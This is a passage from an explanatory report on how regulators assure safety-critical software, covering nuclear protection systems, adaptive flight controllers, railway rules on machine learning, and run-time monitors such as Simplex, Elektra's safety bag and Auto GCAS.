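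In 1991, the British government told Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectorate wanted excellent production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. The first two became the two legs of the approach that British operators still use.

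Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, describes part of the independent assessment. The analysts used MALPAS, a tool that works on a translated version of the source code. It traces the routes through each procedure and the flow of data along them, then derives formulas for the outputs in terms of the inputs. Analysts can compare these formulas with the specification, as the Darlington teams did with their tables, or have the tool check the code against a mathematical statement of what it should do. As at Darlington, the code had not been written for this kind of analysis. To guard against compiler faults, Nuclear Electric's engineers also developed a way to show that the computers' memory chips held a faithful translation of the source code.

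Nuclear Electric tested the equipment too. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to test a representative set of the hardware with a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Judging the results of tens of thousands of tests is harder than running them, because somebody has to predict the correct result of each one, usually with another program. When the prediction and the test result disagree, the error may be in either. At Darlington, staff processed test results by hand and fell several months behind. When Parnas visited, he asked to see the results of one test and found a discrepancy.

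The reliability claim was the most disputed part of the case. Nuclear Electric had aimed for a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the lowest that the inspectorate's draft guidance allowed for software. Static analysis could give reviewers more confidence in the program, but they could not use it to determine whether the pfd was 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴. According to some later accounts, the case finally relied on 10⁻³, which takes a tenth as many failure-free tests to demonstrate. The weaker claim was acceptable because the plant also had a non-computerised secondary protection system that covers the more frequent faults. The inspectorate gave its consent, and the station began supplying electricity in February 1995.

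MALPAS remains in use. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins would apply it to Britain's next nuclear station, in the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A plant could also have two teams write the trip software separately and hope that they make different mistakes. The main evidence against relying on this is the experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, shortly before the dispute at Darlington peaked.

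Students at two American universities wrote the 27 programs, which decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the experiment. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million test inputs, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On some inputs, as many as eight failed. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made unrelated mistakes that affected the same unusual inputs.

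Critics objected that students are not professional engineers and that a stricter development process would have removed many of the shared faults. Better programmers would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still tend to find the same cases difficult.

Two programs that use different measurements, such as pressure and neutron power, solve different problems, so their difficult inputs are less likely to coincide than those of two programs written to one specification. At Darlington, each shutdown system had to use two such measurements, and the two systems had to have different computers and different ways of stopping the reaction. Both systems still depend on the engineers who analyse accidents. If those engineers set every limit too high, both systems will trip too late, however different their software is.

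### Backups without software

The surest way to keep a backup system from sharing a programming error or compiler fault with the main system is to build it without software, though its hardware can still contain design mistakes. In 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the control and protection systems of the EPR, a French reactor design, were not independent enough of each other. For the British version, AREVA NP and EDF added a non-computerised safety system on a separate platform called UNICORN. With this approach, the plant's owner has to maintain two technologies, and suppliers of the older one may disappear.

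Programmable logic avoids some of the problems of software but not all of them. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose internal circuits engineers configure for one job. It needs no operating system, and each function can have its own circuit, so functions don't have to wait for one another. In 2009, the NRC approved FPGA-based controls for closing the steam and feedwater lines at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. However, engineers write the circuit description in a language much like a programming language, and software tools translate it. An error in the description would end up in every channel, so common-cause failure remains possible. The International Electrotechnical Commission has a separate standard, IEC 62566, for using these chips in category A functions.

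### When American plants may do without an automatic backup

In the United States, the Commission that heads the NRC set its policy on this in 1993. The applicant had to assume that a hidden design fault disabled the digital system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, then calculate the consequences. The calculation could use realistic ("best-estimate") assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones. If the fault could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide another way to perform that function, or an adequate substitute, and document why the same fault was unlikely to affect it. The backup did not have to meet the full requirements for safety equipment if its quality was good enough.

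In August 2022, the NRC's executive director asked the Commission to let applicants also argue from risk, which could justify having no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The Commission agreed, with edits, in May 2023. Under the revised policy, NRC reviewers still expect the applicant to analyse every postulated common-cause failure, but the applicant may use best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both. The depth of the assessment must match the system's importance to risk.

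NRC staff apply the policy through a review guide, Branch Technical Position 7-19 (BTP 7-19). The NRC drafted Revision 9 to carry out the 2023 decision. One commenter wanted to limit the guide to equipment classed as safety-related. The staff disagreed because the Commission had written its policy for digital control systems in general.

The new option helps more with rare accidents than with common ones. If engineers expect one kind of accident once in a million years, they can assume that the software always fails in it, and the plant still faces an unprotected accident only once in a million years. If that is tolerable, a backup adds little. For an accident expected once a century, the applicant would have to justify a pfd of no more than 10⁻⁴ (one failure in 10,000 demands) to get the same result, and a backup is probably easier to defend.

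### Limerick's new protection system

The largest recent American upgrade is at Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant whose two boiling water reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990. Constellation (2026), the plant's owner, puts the cost of the digital modernisation at $167 million. One digital protection system will replace several analogue ones, so a software fault could affect functions that used to run on separate equipment.

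Constellation applied in September 2022 and received approval on 2 January 2026. The approval letter, NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 supplementary letters from the company. One replaced the whole application because the original had mistakenly included confidential information in its public parts.

With the approval, the NRC also no longer classes Limerick's redundant reactivity control system as safety-related. That system provides another way to reduce the reactor's power if the normal trip fails. Some hardware testing was unfinished when the NRC gave its approval. Before Unit 1 restarts with the new system, Constellation must show that critical components can withstand earthquakes, the conditions inside the plant and electromagnetic interference.

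The NRC calls Limerick the first operating plant that it has authorised to replace multiple analogue safety systems with a single digital one in a major retrofit. Limerick was not the first plant to install digital protection computers, since Duke Energy installed TELEPERM XS computers in the three reactors at its Oconee plant in South Carolina between 2011 and 2013.

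## Deciding whether a component may learn or change in service

Darlington's licence forbade all software changes until the redesign. Few licences are that strict, but every approval covers one fixed configuration of program, constants and hardware. A railway supplier may alter approved software, but CENELEC requires a safety impact analysis for every reported problem or enhancement.

A component that learns in service changes its own parameters, perhaps many times a second, so an hour after take-off, an aircraft that uses one is running a configuration that nobody has tested.

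### From fixed logic to online learning

Engineers use the word "adaptive" for designs that a reviewer would treat very differently.

| Design | What changes in service | What a reviewer can examine beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed logic | Only the program's ordinary variables | The program and all its constants |
| Gain scheduling | Which entries of a fixed table the program uses | Every entry, and the rule for moving between them |
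| Frozen model | Only its inputs and outputs, because training ended before approval | The parameters, though few of them mean anything to a reader |
| Online learning | The parameters themselves | The learning rule, and any limits on what it can produce |

A gain is the number by which a controller multiplies an error to decide how far to move a control surface. At twice the speed, a degree of elevator produces about four times the force, so the controller needs about a quarter of the gain. Suppose a table lists the correct gains for two speeds, 1.2 at 100 metres per second and 0.3 at 200. At 150, a straight line between the two entries gives 0.75, but the correct gain is about 0.53. A reviewer can find this error by hand calculation. The designer then adds an entry for 150 or shows that the aircraft is stable with a gain of 0.75. Because the whole table exists before the first flight, the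 applicant can verify it like any other data.

Now suppose a controller adjusts its own gain. In every cycle it raises the gain by 1% if the control surface is steady and lowers it by 5% if the surface is oscillating. The code is a few lines long, two tests satisfy MC/DC, the execution time is short and bounded, and the same inputs and starting gain always give the same result. The program would pass nearly every check in the previous sections, but its gain at any moment depends on every reading since the controller started. At ten readings a second, the gain changes 36,000 times in an hour's flight.

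Engineers can confine the learned gain to a range, say 0.2 to 1.2. They then have to show that the aircraft is safe with any gain in that range at any speed. If it is, a fixed gain in that range would also be safe, and the learning only improves the handling. Where safety depends on the learning, limiting the gain is not enough to show that the aircraft is safe.

### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

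The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from thick air to the edge of space and back within minutes, so no single gain could suit the whole flight. The third X-15 had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that worked much like the rule above. It kept the gain just below the level at which the control surfaces began to oscillate, so the pilot felt nearly the same response at any speed.

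On 15 November 1967, during this aircraft's 65th flight, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the nose drift far off course, possibly because he misread a display. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA analysis, the aircraft entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of the resulting spin at about 120,000 feet, diving into thicker air, where the controller needed to reduce the gain quickly. Instead, the controller began driving the tail surfaces back and forth, and it did not reduce the gain enough while this oscillation lasted. The accelerations incapacitated Adams, and the aircraft broke up.

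The adaptive controller probably removed the last chance of recovery, although it did not start this chain of events. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the behaviour with a detailed model of the MH-96 and a simulated aircraft. They then used later theory to design a replacement they call provably correct.

The early hardware was crude. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, noted that the systems NASA had flown were experimental or prototypes and nobody had seriously tried to optimise them. But the newer proofs hold only under certain conditions. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, added a self-tuning part to a gain-scheduled controller and proved that the system's response stays within bounds, provided the commands vary slowly enough.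 A pilot whose aircraft has just lost part of a wing may move the stick too quickly to meet that condition. Even when the condition is met, the bounds may allow a response too large for the aircraft to survive.

### NASA's neural networks on an F-15

NASA tried both frozen and learning networks on a modified F-15 fighter. In 1999, engineers flew a network they had trained on the ground. It estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls, replacing the large tables the controller would otherwise have used. Because the network did not change in flight, for a reviewer it was closer to gain scheduling than to the MH-96.

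A later version learned during flight. It compared the aircraft's motion with how an ideal aircraft would have moved, and adjusted its corrections to reduce the difference. To simulate damage, engineers had the software hold one of the two moving tail surfaces still, as if it had jammed. Pilots then flew the aircraft with and without the learning switched on.

John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported mixed results in 2007. Learning generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll the pilots tended to get into an oscillation in which each correction added to the next swing. The team had not expected all of this from its simulations. The flights showed that online learning can help a real aircraft with a simulated failure, but they cannot show how often it would make things worse, because they were few and were flown by test pilots with a conventional controller as a fallback.

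### The evidence that an online learner cannot supply

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reviewed five decades of research and found no commercial deployment of controllers that truly learn, which Jacklin blamed on the certification process. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer et al., 2015), a NASA-sponsored study by the avionics company Rockwell Collins and a research firm, surveyed the adaptive and intelligent algorithms proposed for civil aircraft and identified the gaps in certifying each approach. The researchers expected adaptive control to make aircraft safer in adverse conditions.

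Several of DO-178C's objectives cause trouble for an online learner:

- The applicant can write low-level requirements for the learning rule, but not for the values it will arrive at.
- Each line of code traces to a requirement. A learned gain traces only to the weather, the pilot and the aircraft's previous movements.
- A test result applies to the parameters at the time of the test. Once they change, the applicant has to argue that the result still holds.
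- Structural coverage cannot distinguish a good gain from a dangerous one, because both use the same code.
- Configuration records identify exactly what the regulator approved, and the aircraft soon stops matching them.

Freezing the model solves the third and fifth of these problems but not the others. EASA's proposed guidance for trained models has therefore started with models that stop learning before approval.

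In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) partly blamed standards themselves. They work well in conservative fields, where committees can write down the lessons of earlier systems, but less well where designs change faster than experience accumulates. He preferred an assurance case for the particular system. That would free an applicant from objectives that do not fit, but the applicant would still need evidence about gains the system has not yet learned.

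### The railway rule on machine learning

EN 50716's table of architecture techniques marks both "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and dynamic reconfiguration as NR (not recommended) at SIL 1 to 4. At Basic Integrity, it gives both a dash, meaning no recommendation for or against.

CENELEC highly recommends two other techniques at SIL 3 and 4. In graceful degradation, a damaged system drops its less important functions, in an order the designers chose beforehand, instead of reassigning them. Memorising executed cases is almost the opposite of online learning. The team records how the program executes during approval, and in service the system takes a safe action if an execution does not match the record.

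The machine learning row makes no distinction between frozen models and online learning, so the rule is much broader than a rule against learning in service. In its guidance, CENELEC explains that the standard's method breaks the system's requirements down into software requirements, then into components, and checks every step. Nobody breaks requirements down in this way to produce a trained model. The training algorithm and the software that runs the model are conventional programs, and the supplier has to develop them to the relevant SIL. For the model itself, CENELEC names four problems that it is not confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development:

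1. The training data must contain enough cases to make an unfamiliar situation in service sufficiently unlikely.
2. Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so engineers cannot tell what their tests covered or use static analysis to fill the gaps.
3. People use machine learning for situations that they could not specify in advance, which makes it hard to check that the model has learned the correct function.
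4. A tiny change to a picture can completely change how the model classifies it, because the model relies on correlations instead of causes.

The second point is overstated, since researchers have proved some properties of small networks. But all four points apply even to a frozen model, so a supplier cannot answer them by promising to switch off learning.

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, prA1, that leaves the ratings unchanged. It clarifies that the table covers functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. A supplier may therefore use a language model to draft code or tests, under the standard's ordinary rules for tools. If the tool depends on a model that its vendor keeps updating, the supplier should record the version and consider keeping a local copy. The draft also removes a 2023 statement that only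 industries without rigorous software verification were building machine learning into their products and processes.

Because standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical systems are still at an early stage, CENELEC did not relax the ratings. Comments were due by 26 June 2026, and publication was scheduled for April 2027.

The rules for factory machinery seem firmer. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues write in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (2024) that traditional functional safety requirements do not permit AI-based algorithms in safety circuits. They add that such an algorithm could still make a system safer if it ran in one channel and a conventional program ran in the other, since the two would probably not make the same mistakes. The Knight and Leveson experiment is a reason to measure how often both channels fail together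 before relying on this difference.

### What freezing a model solves

For now, France's railway safety authority, EPSF, expects learning to stop when a system enters service and a "black box" to record the system's inputs. A working group explains in EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) that investigators must be able to replay an incident, which requires those inputs and the model as it was at the time. The group lists whether freezing is necessary and sufficient as an open question. Freezing probably isn't necessary for replay alone, since a system could log every change to its parameters, but a log doesn't help the regulator decide beforehand whether the changes will be safe.

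EPSF also requires demonstrated accuracy for each output within a stated scope of use, monitoring to confirm that this accuracy lasts, and staff with the skills and tools to question the output. It attaches 16 open questions to these requirements and disclaims expertise in machine learning.

Its main example is a camera system that classifies what lies ahead of a train. The train brakes if the system reports a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, and carries on if it reports a clear track. If it reports smoke, the train goes as fast as allowed, because stopping beside a fire would be dangerous. Mistaking a tree for a rock does no harm because the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could kill them. The safety case therefore depends on how often reports of "clear" and "smoke" are wrong, and the model's overall accuracy is a poor measure of that.

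A frozen model can also become wrong when its operating conditions change. The railway may introduce a new type of signal, the camera may age, or a replacement windscreen may have a different tint. An online learner might adjust to the new conditions, but a frozen model needs retraining. Retraining produces a new configuration, and EPSF asks whether regulators should review certification periodically.

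In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland worked out what evidence a frozen model would need. They left out systems that continue to learn in service because that problem is "far more complicated".

Their statistical method is to train the model, freeze it, and test it on a large representative sample. If it gets all n cases right, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of an error is at most 3/n. This is the same formula as for failure-free testing, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. Demonstrating a dangerous failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lenient end of SIL 1, takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred trains running day and night could collect in about four months. For the lenient end of SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour,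 the same trains would need more than 340 years.

Braband and Schäbe conclude that testing or experience in service can support only a low SIL. For a higher SIL, the supplier needs an analytical model of at least part of the process that generates the data. They think such a model may be feasible for sensors with well-understood physics. They consider neural networks a difficult choice for this kind of safety case because the networks are hard to explain.

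Braband and Schäbe also call AI "not deterministic", which is confusing because a frozen network normally gives repeatable output. They describe a problem that this repeatability creates. If validation turns up a picture that the model gets wrong, the model will get it wrong every time and will probably fail on similar ones, which raises the question of whether an operator may put a system with a known error into service. Braband and Schäbe think operators may have to accept some errors and count them toward the permitted failure rate. Retraining the model instead may correct that picture but cause errors on others, and the count of failure-free cases then has to start again.

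### Nuclear regulators

In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published principles for developing AI systems for nuclear uses. The regulators ask developers to consider both how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without a person, and to manage the system throughout its life, including any decline in performance. The paper is advisory, so an applicant who wanted a learning component in a category A function would still have to satisfy the existing rules.

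Nuclear plants face little pressure to let safety software learn in service. A trip limit that changed during operation would undermine the accident analysis that justifies it. Early uses of AI at nuclear plants have not involved reactor control. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, for example, has used generative AI to search its documents.

### Whether refusing adaptation has cost lives

The best reason to want online learning in a flight controller is to cope with damage, because designers cannot write a table entry for every way an aircraft might lose part of a wing. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, called adaptive flight control "critically needed" to keep a damaged aircraft manageable.

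The 1989 crash of United Airlines Flight 232 is often cited in discussions of adaptive flight control. An engine disintegrated and disabled all three hydraulic systems, and 112 people died. Without hydraulics, an adaptive controller could not have moved the control surfaces either. The pilots steered with the engines, and NASA later wrote software to do the same and landed an MD-11 airliner with it in 1995. Airlines did not adopt the software, even though it did not need to learn.

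In 1992, an El Al Boeing 747 freighter lost both engines from its right wing and crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam, killing 43 people. European researchers later simulated the flight and found that fault-tolerant controllers could have kept the aircraft controllable. But that 747 had no fly-by-wire computer to run such a controller, so the crash is not evidence that certification rules caused deaths. A similar crash today would make a stronger case, because many more airliners have the necessary computers.

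An adaptive controller held in reserve for damaged aircraft needs either an automatic or a manual switch. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and doubts that pilots would ever use a manual one. Suppose, for illustration, that damage that adaptive control could overcome happens once in 100 million flight hours, and that the damage detector gives a false alarm once in a million flight hours. The system will then switch over in 100 healthy aircraft for every damaged one. If the adaptive controller loses more than one in 100 of those healthy aircraft, it destroys more aircraft than it saves, even if it saves every damaged one. Leaving it on all the time avoids the switch but exposes every flight to the risks of learning. Rushby proposes a run-time monitor with a certified controller as backup, although he notes that damage brings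 the switching problem back.

On the railways, the NR mark mainly delays driverless trains on open lines, where a train would have to detect obstacles itself. Driverless metros avoid the problem by keeping people off the track. A camera might eventually detect a person on the line sooner than a driver does, and refusing it would then lead to deaths. Braband and Schäbe say an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. A railway can therefore already get part of the benefit with a camera that assists the driver, although the driver can still miss whatever the camera misses.

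## Putting a simple checker around a complex component

A supplier who cannot verify a complex component may still be able to verify simpler safeguards placed between it and the machinery. A simple program called a run-time monitor checks each output of the component against a safety rule before it reaches the machinery, and a simple backup takes over if the output breaks the rule. Reviewers then apply the methods of the earlier sections to the monitor and the backup, and spend much less effort on the complex component. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

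*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why this approach is appealing. Verifying the safety of the whole system doesn't get harder as the complex component grows, and the supplier doesn't have to repeat that verification when the component changes. The second reason would matter a great deal to someone who has to keep retraining a model that is frozen in operation.

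### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the United States in the 1990s. It has a complex controller, a simple backup controller and a decision module, which is the monitor. In each cycle:

1. Both controllers read the sensors and work out a command.
2. The decision module predicts where the complex controller's command would take the system by the next check.
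3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the module passes the complex controller's command to the machinery.
4. Otherwise, it passes the backup's command.

In the third step, the monitor has to keep the system in states from which the backup can hold it within its limits from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable. This requirement is stricter than checking whether the system is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

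Suppose the car's speed is v and its brakes reduce that speed by b every second. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The decision module checks only once every T seconds, and between checks the complex controller might accelerate at the car's maximum rate, a. The module should therefore pass the command only if the distance to the wall is at least

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, with maximum braking b = 5 m/s² and maximum acceleration a = 3 m/s², the car can stop in 40 metres. If the module checks ten times a second, it has to start braking when the wall is 43.2 metres away. If it checks once a second, it has to start at 74.4 metres. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a similar check, which calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. If the system starts in a recoverable state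 and every command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, the system always remains recoverable.

An aircraft has many more variables than a car, and its recoverable states rarely fit a simple formula. For some backup controllers, engineers can calculate a region in advance and write it as xᵀPx < 1, where x lists the aircraft's speeds and angles and P is a fixed table of numbers. The monitor then needs only a few multiplications. The region usually leaves out some states from which the backup could recover, so the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary. A monitor that simulates the recovery in flight can intervene later, but it takes longer to run, and engineers must bound its execution time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem in designing the switch.

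The module also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it does so too soon, the system may switch back and forth between the controllers, which can itself make the system unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a module that waits until the backup has had time to stabilise the vehicle.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not require proving the backup controller safe beforehand. A monitor checks the proposed commands while the system runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

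All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that they become invalid if the real vehicle behaves very differently. They also depend on the monitor and backup running correctly. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating system crash could stop the controller, monitor and backup at once. A designer therefore needs strong partitions or a separate computer.

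### Elektra's safety bag

Railway engineers used a similar design before Simplex, and they call the checker a safety bag. It runs separately from the main program and follows its own specification. It only has to check that the main program's commands are safe, so a command that sends a train to the wrong platform by a safe route would pass.

Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking called Elektra in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes it as having two channels of different design. One, a conventional program, works out the commands. The other is the safety bag, which Peter Klein described in a 1991 article as an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people.

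Suppose a signaller requests a route out of a station. The first channel may have to queue the request, move several sets of points, deal with one that sticks, and update the display. Before the signal clears, the safety bag has to check only the interlocking's basic conditions, such as locked points and no conflicting route. Checking these conditions is much easier than operating the station, and the rules are well established. Bădău notes in *Railway Interlockings* (2022) that the safety principles have mostly stayed the same for a century and a half, as equipment changed from mechanical to electric to electronic.

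Requiring two channels to agree makes stoppages more frequent. If each computer is out of action for one hour in a thousand, a system that needs both will be down for about two hours in a thousand. Alcatel countered this by putting three computers in each channel and taking a majority vote. The system would then be down for only about six hours in a million, provided that the computers break down independently. Triplication doesn't help with programming errors, which the safety bag is meant to catch.

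### The ASTM standard for aircraft

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), ASTM standard F3269, sets rules for this kind of design in aviation. It is mainly for drones, though it may also suit aspects of crewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that its makers did not develop under accepted aviation practice. The function could be a neural network or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable.

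The standard adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and backup (which it calls a recovery function), because even a perfect monitor will make wrong decisions if its altitude reading is wrong. A range check will reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, but not one of 200 degrees when the aircraft's heading is 100. The input manager must therefore also compare readings with what engineers know about how the aircraft moves.

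The designer sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit that triggers the recovery function. The gap between them has to allow for everything from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre.

The designer must also work out the conditions in which the arrangement works. ASTM defines the arrangement's coverage as the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor relies on a terrain map of one county, and its only recovery function is a parachute that needs 50 metres of height. The arrangement then covers flight above 50 metres in that county, but the designer has to find another solution for take-off and landing.

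ASTM intends designers to be able to update the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. It also tells them not to use a monitor to compensate for a poorly designed complex function.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In ASTM's first worked example, the complex function is a human pilot, who cannot be verified to DO-178C, and the checker is a system that takes control when the pilot is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force put one such system, Auto GCAS, on its F-16s in 2014.

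Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains how the system works. The computer predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the computer first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5-G climb and then returns control to the pilot. As with the Simplex switching condition, the computer has to act while the climb can still clear the ground.

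In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Testing had ended in 2010, after 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that a recovery fails at most about one time in 560. That falls far short of the standard for flight controls, but it is very good for a system that acts only when the pilot would otherwise die.

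The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Such counts depend on judging what the pilot would have done without help. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves for the F-22, which has a different version, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, considers only one definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. Even so, the armed forces evidently think the system works, since the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in 2026, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will follow.

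### Multiplying the two probabilities

An applicant who puts a simple channel beside a complex one needs to know how much reliability to claim for the pair. Multiplying failure probabilities was wrong for separately written versions of a program, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplication is legitimate. The question came from Sizewell B, where Littlewood had been involved in the difficult assessment of a protection system with a large computerised channel and a much simpler hard-wired one.

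Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand. For the simple channel, let p_B be the probability that it is imperfect, which means that it contains a fault that would make it fail dangerously on at least one demand. If the simple channel is perfect, the system is safe whatever the complex one does. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex one does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect:

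system pfd ≤ p_A × p_B

The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A difficult demand that makes the complex channel fail can't introduce a fault into the simple one.

With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Testing the whole system to that bound with 99% confidence would take about 460,000 demands without a failure. Testing the complex channel to 10⁻³ takes about 4,600, and the remaining factor of 10⁻² comes from examining a small program very thoroughly.

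The result depends on several assumptions:

- The system has a safe state, and either channel can bring it about alone.
- The safety property is the right one, because "perfect" means only that the channel never violates it.
- The figure for the complex channel comes from tests that resemble real use.
- The two channels have no common cause of failure, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding about what counts as dangerous.

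Assessors can never be sure of the last one, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term for this doubt. They suggest 10⁻⁵, which raises the total in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. As the channels improve, this term soon makes up most of the total. If the figure for each channel were 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly over 10⁻⁵.

The value of p_B is the weakest number in the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, carefully verified channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests would show that the channel is imperfect and invalidate the claim.

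The formula also shows why ASTM is right to discourage poor complex functions. If an applicant knows nothing about the complex channel, they have to assume p_A is 1, and the bound is then p_B. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the monitor is imperfect, the applicant can claim a bound of only 10⁻². A component that keeps learning in service has this problem, because its test results go out of date.

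Flight controls work continuously instead of waiting for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates for them. If a complex controller violates a safety property once in 100,000 hours and its monitor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, undetected violations happen at most once in 100 million hours, plus any caused by sensors the two share. Littlewood and Rushby note that ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, already suggests that a level C controller with a level A monitor can serve as a level A system.

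### When the monitor intervenes wrongly

A monitor can also cause an accident by acting when nothing is wrong. The multiplication above doesn't apply to this risk, because only the monitor can raise a false alarm and a better complex component doesn't make one less likely. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that the applicant needs either very strong evidence about the monitor (they mention a one-in-a-million chance of imperfection) or a system in which false alarms do little harm. Extensive tests without a false alarm can relax the first requirement.

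On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which the designers of a monitor had considered physically implausible. When the monitor received data showing that rate, it treated this as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The monitor did what its specification required, so a proof that its code met the specification would not have revealed the problem.

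Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers was producing the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. A false alarm from such a monitor would do little harm, because the pilots would only have to work through a checklist.

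The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same conflict, since fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. Shapiro gives the system's requirements in order of priority as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because a system that took over the controls during a normal low pass could kill a pilot who was in no danger. The designers therefore had Auto GCAS intervene only when a crash is almost certain, which leaves less margin for the recovery.

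### CLEARSY's check on a learned model

CLEARSY, which develops the main tool for the B method, proposes a design of this kind for trains in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026). A trained model examines camera images and reports, for example, that the track ahead is clear. An independent controller then checks the geometry of the path the model found, including the distance between the rails, whether they are parallel and how sharply they curve. CLEARSY did the study for the International Union of Railways and built a proof of concept with U-Net, a type of neural network that labels each pixel of an image.

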